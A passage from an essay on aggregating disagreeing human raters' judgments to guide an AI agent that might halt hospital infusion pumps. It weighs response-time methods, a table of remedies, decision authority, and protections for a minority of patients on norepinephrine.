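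The method works even if each rater is anonymous and answers only once. Echenique and colleagues tested it on simulated data and on a real dataset of choices between rewards at different times. An estimate based only on people's choices remained biased however much data it used, while the new method did about as well as one that was given the amount of evidence people needed before deciding. They didn't test it on moral judgments, and standard preference datasets don't record response times.

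The formula's assumptions look doubtful for the pump case. The basic version assumes that all raters need the same amount of evidence before answering and that none starts out leaning toward one answer, but many people in Chen and Krajbich's experiment did seem to start with a leaning. A conscientious rater who thinks hard because forty lives are at stake would look almost indifferent, while a careless one who clicks after a second would seem to feel strongly. Carelessness is especially harmful because the formula gives the fastest answers the most weight. Echenique and colleagues suggest adjustments for reading time and for differences in raters' caution, but the adjustment for caution still has to distinguish a cautious rater from one with a weak preference.

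### Matching the remedy to the disagreement

The best option depends on why the raters disagree. A developer can find out by asking some of them the same questions again later and by asking for their estimates of the facts separately from their verdicts.

| Option | They disagree about facts | They disagree about values | They contradict themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the split | Repeats mistakes that a check could correct | Gives each side a share at random | Copies the noise |
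| Present several answers | Shows a nurse what to check | Helps someone else decide | Makes wavering look like two firm camps |
| Penalise contested outputs | May reject the right action because people dispute it | Protects strong opponents, if raters score inaction too | Avoids close calls for little reason |
| Ask a human | Works if that person can find out in time | Works if that person has authority | Helps little if that person also wavers |
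| Follow fixed rules | Can fail when the facts are unusual | Settles the question openly | Keeps the wavering out of the agent's behaviour |
| Collect considered judgments | Helps if raters learn more | Leaves firm disagreements in place | Averages out much of the noise |
| Use response times | Doesn't show who is right | Estimates how strongly people feel | Gives hesitant answers less weight |

For the pump agent, a specific rule written beforehand, combined with an immediate page to a nurse, looks best. The raters' judgments would still help in writing the rule. Penalising contested answers seems better suited to chatbots, which can usually find a reply that nobody minds.

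### Who decides when values differ

Raters recruited online can provide evidence about what the public would accept, but neither they nor a small team at an AI company has authority over patients on a hospital ward. When the disagreement is about values, someone with a legitimate claim to decide should do so.

OpenAI's chain of command is one model for dividing the responsibility. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. For the pumps, the law and the AI developer could set the outer limits, and the hospital could write the rule for its own wards. Patients, including those who depend on drugs that can't safely be stopped, should have a say in the rule, and so should the nurses who would have to deal with the results. The hospital should also publish the rule, because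 it may care more than patients do about avoiding lawsuits, and a bad rule is harder to challenge if nobody outside the hospital has seen it.

The people writing the rule may still be split 55 to 45. Majority rule gives each person's view the same weight and doesn't require measuring how strongly anyone feels. If strong objections counted for more, people would have a reason to exaggerate them. A minority veto also favors one side. If 45 people can block the halt, the agent waits, even though the other 55 believe that waiting will kill forty patients.

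The case for protecting a strongly opposed minority is that a majority can impose a grave loss on a few people for a modest gain to everyone else. Buyl and colleagues mention the worry that training on a single correct label leads to a "tyranny of the majority". Suppose 36 of the 40 patients would be somewhat safer with their pumps halted, while the other four are on norepinephrine and might die if theirs were halted. If all 40 voted in their own interest, the four would be outvoted however bad the outcome was for them.

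These four have a much stronger claim to protection than people who would suffer no harm but strongly disapprove of a machine making the decision. If everyone with a strong conviction had a veto, the group could hardly adopt any rule, including a rule to wait. Majority rule is reasonable when everyone faces similar risks, but people who would bear most of the harm should have protections that a simple majority can't remove.

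Sometimes the rule can avoid that choice. The agent could halt the 36 pumps, leave the other four running, and send the nurse to those four beds first. Those four patients would still be in danger if their pumps were faulty, so the hospital should ask patients who need norepinephrine which risk they prefer, if they are well enough to answer.
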